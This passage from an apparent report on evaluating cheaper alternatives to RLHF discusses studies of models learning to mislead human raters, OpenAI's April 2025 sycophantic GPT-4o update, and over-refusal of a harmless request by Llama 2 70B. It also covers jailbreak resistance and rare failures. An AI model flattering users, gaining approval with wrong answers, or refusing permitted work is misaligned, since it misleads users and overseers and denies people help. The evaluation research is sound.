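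Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that training had cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward models were not given the passages. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not assess whether its answers were correct. Even before PPO, the SFT model chose answer B 88.5% of the time.

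The critics then reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The original researchers defended both choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to do without it. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its setup as standard practice.

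The critics are right that most developers would treat the missing text as a bug, and their rerun is good evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy when the models have the information they need. But they go too far in blaming the missing text alone for the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern did not return, so the change of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered. They also didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have approved more of the better-trained model's wrong answers.

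The programming result is less affected, but roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut, and a 384-token limit on answers may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The reward there was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, not a learned reward model's score. The researchers chose it to imitate how the students checked programs. Their control supports them on one point, since models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong.

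Wen, Zhong and colleagues show that training for approval can inflate approval when neither the reward model nor the rater can check the answer. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens in a well-run pipeline. When comparing a cheaper method with RLHF, they can guard against it by having experts check a sample of both models' answers without a time limit, and by reporting how many wrong answers the ordinary raters had approved.

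### A ChatGPT update that users liked

Users' approval misled OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

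The update had passed its tests. Before release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and records their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they use it. These users seemed to like the update, and automatic evaluations of its skills and behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reaction. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they did not check whether a model was too agreeable to ordinary ones.

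OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A team that replaces part of the RLHF pipeline with something cheaper could make the same mistake if it tests each replacement separately but never tests the finished model for behaviour the old reward had restrained.

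This test compared two versions of a product, not RLHF with a cheaper method, and OpenAI did not publish the size of the users' preference. It is still a clear example of a preference test failing at a large company. A person who asks whether to quit a job may well prefer the reply that applauds the idea, and will rate it before finding out how the decision turns out. OpenAI wrote in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

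OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. Researchers can run a simple version of these evaluations by asking a model factual questions, asking them again with the user stating a wrong belief, and counting how many right answers become wrong. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time on the plain questions, but when the user states a wrong belief, the first is right 76% of the time and the second 60%. Users who hold those beliefs might prefer the second model.

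### Unfamiliar prompts and varied responses

Test prompts usually resemble the training prompts, so results on them reveal little about how a model handles unfamiliar ones. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT, best-of-n and RLHF on prompts unlike the training data in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), and measured how varied the responses were. RLHF generalised better than SFT, but its responses were less varied. A win rate on familiar prompts would not have revealed either difference. Adding a few unfamiliar prompts would hardly help if the test reported only an average, so they need a separate win rate.

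Later work suggests that SFT's weakness lies partly in its training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when its training examples varied the wording of the instructions and included step-by-step reasoning. The paper argues that models in earlier experiments had seen the same instructions every time and learned to depend on them.

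A theorem in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It guarantees that SFT does well on a changed mix of problems if each kind of answer needed there made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, where $K$ is the number of possible kinds. With 1,000 kinds, that threshold is about 14%, so at most six kinds could meet it. The guarantee therefore covers a narrow set of cases, though SFT may do well in others too. Neither work studied RLHF on human preferences, but both give researchers a reason to vary the SFT data before concluding that reinforcement learning is needed.

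The loss of variety is harder to see because a win rate normally uses one response per prompt. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, both solve 50%. With four attempts and a reliable way to recognise a right answer, A solves $1-0.5^4\approx94\%$ and B still solves 50%. Variety also matters to someone who asks for ten story ideas or a developer who wants to use best-of-n with the trained model.

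*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found this pattern in models trained with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers much more than SFT did. It improved the model's first attempts but worsened its results over repeated attempts, and it left more problems unsolved on every attempt than SFT did.

Best-of-n can't narrow a model's responses as far as PPO can. It can return a response only if that response is among the $n$ draws, so it can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $n$. If the SFT model gives its most likely response 1% of the time, best-of-16 will give it at most 16% of the time, whereas PPO could in principle give it almost every time.

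RLHF doesn't have to lose this much variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty, which made summaries of Reddit posts 18% more varied than with ordinary PPO for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% more varied for a 3-billion-parameter one. Variety is useful only if the responses are also good, since random text is extremely varied. But if a cheaper method matches RLHF's win rate and gives more varied responses, the win rate understates its value for some uses.

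### Refusals, jailbreaks and rare failures

PICA's results show how far a win rate and a safety test can diverge. The win rates below are against the same older OpenAI model, and the safety scores run from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Tuned version: win rate | Tuned version: safety | PICA: win rate | PICA: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (tuned with RLHF) | 40.5% | 5.00 | 45.9% | 2.09 |
| Llama 2 13B (tuned with RLHF) | 55.3% | 5.00 | 62.8% | 4.37 |
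| Mistral 7B (tuned with SFT) | 62.8% | 2.00 | 66.4% | 4.34 |

PICA had the higher win rate in every row. On Llama 2 7B it was far less safe than RLHF, but on Mistral 7B it was far safer than SFT. If every response had scored either 1 or 5, an average of 2.09 would mean 27% of the responses to harmful prompts were safe.

The safety scores are not comparable between studies. Lin and colleagues gave a tuned Mistral model 4.75, while Liu and colleagues gave the same model 2.00 on the same benchmark. Lin's team used ChatGPT as the judge and Liu's used GPT-4, and they may also have given the model different instructions. A cheaper method and its RLHF baseline therefore have to be compared on the same safety test, with the same judge and system prompt.

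Ordinary win rates miss such differences because harmful requests are rare among everyday prompts. If harmful requests make up 1% of a test and the cheaper method loses on all of them, its win rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%. Reporting harmless rates separately, as the RLAIF study does, avoids this problem.

A refusal test needs both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Lin and colleagues found that the RLHF version of Llama 2 70B refused a harmless request to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Reporting refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts separately matters because a cheaper method could match RLHF's average by making fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other.

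**Jailbreaks.** Resistance to deliberate attacks needs its own test because attackers choose their prompts and can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success against the RLHF model and a 1% chance against the cheaper one. Both would look safe in a test with one attempt per request. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 10% against the RLHF model and 63% against the cheaper one. If a method works only through the prompt, anyone who can replace the prompt also gets the base model back. Without examples, Llama 2 7B scored 1.05 out of 5 for safety, almost the lowest score possible.

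**Rare failures.** Some failures are too rare for an ordinary test to find reliably. Suppose the RLHF model gives a dangerous response once in 10,000 prompts and the cheaper method once in 1,000. In a product that handles 10 million prompts a day, the RLHF model would give 1,000 dangerous responses a day and the cheaper method 10,000. But the difference would change the win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a test with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would have a 45% chance of containing no failure by the cheaper method. If a model has no failures in $n$ random prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. For 805 prompts this is 0.37%, almost four times the cheaper method's true rate. Researchers get more information by writing prompts that are likely to cause the failure, although the failure rate on those prompts doesn't estimate the rate in normal use.

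### Which measures to add

Researchers don't need all of these tests for every comparison. A sycophancy test is necessary for a medical assistant but may not be for a summarisation tool. As with win rates, each test should include the SFT model.

| Added measure | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Questions and coding tasks with known answers | A confident style without the knowledge or skill behind it |
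| Conversations with follow-up questions | Methods that work only on the first answer |
| Expert checks without a time limit, on both models | Wrong answers that ordinary raters approve |
| Questions repeated with a user's wrong belief added | Sycophancy |
| A separate win rate on unfamiliar prompts | Quality that depends on familiar topics or wording |
| Several responses to each prompt | Loss of variety, and less benefit from repeated attempts |
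| Refusal rates on harmful and on harmless prompts | Unsafe compliance and excessive caution |
| Repeated attacks, and prompts written to cause failures | Weak jailbreak resistance and rare but serious mistakes |
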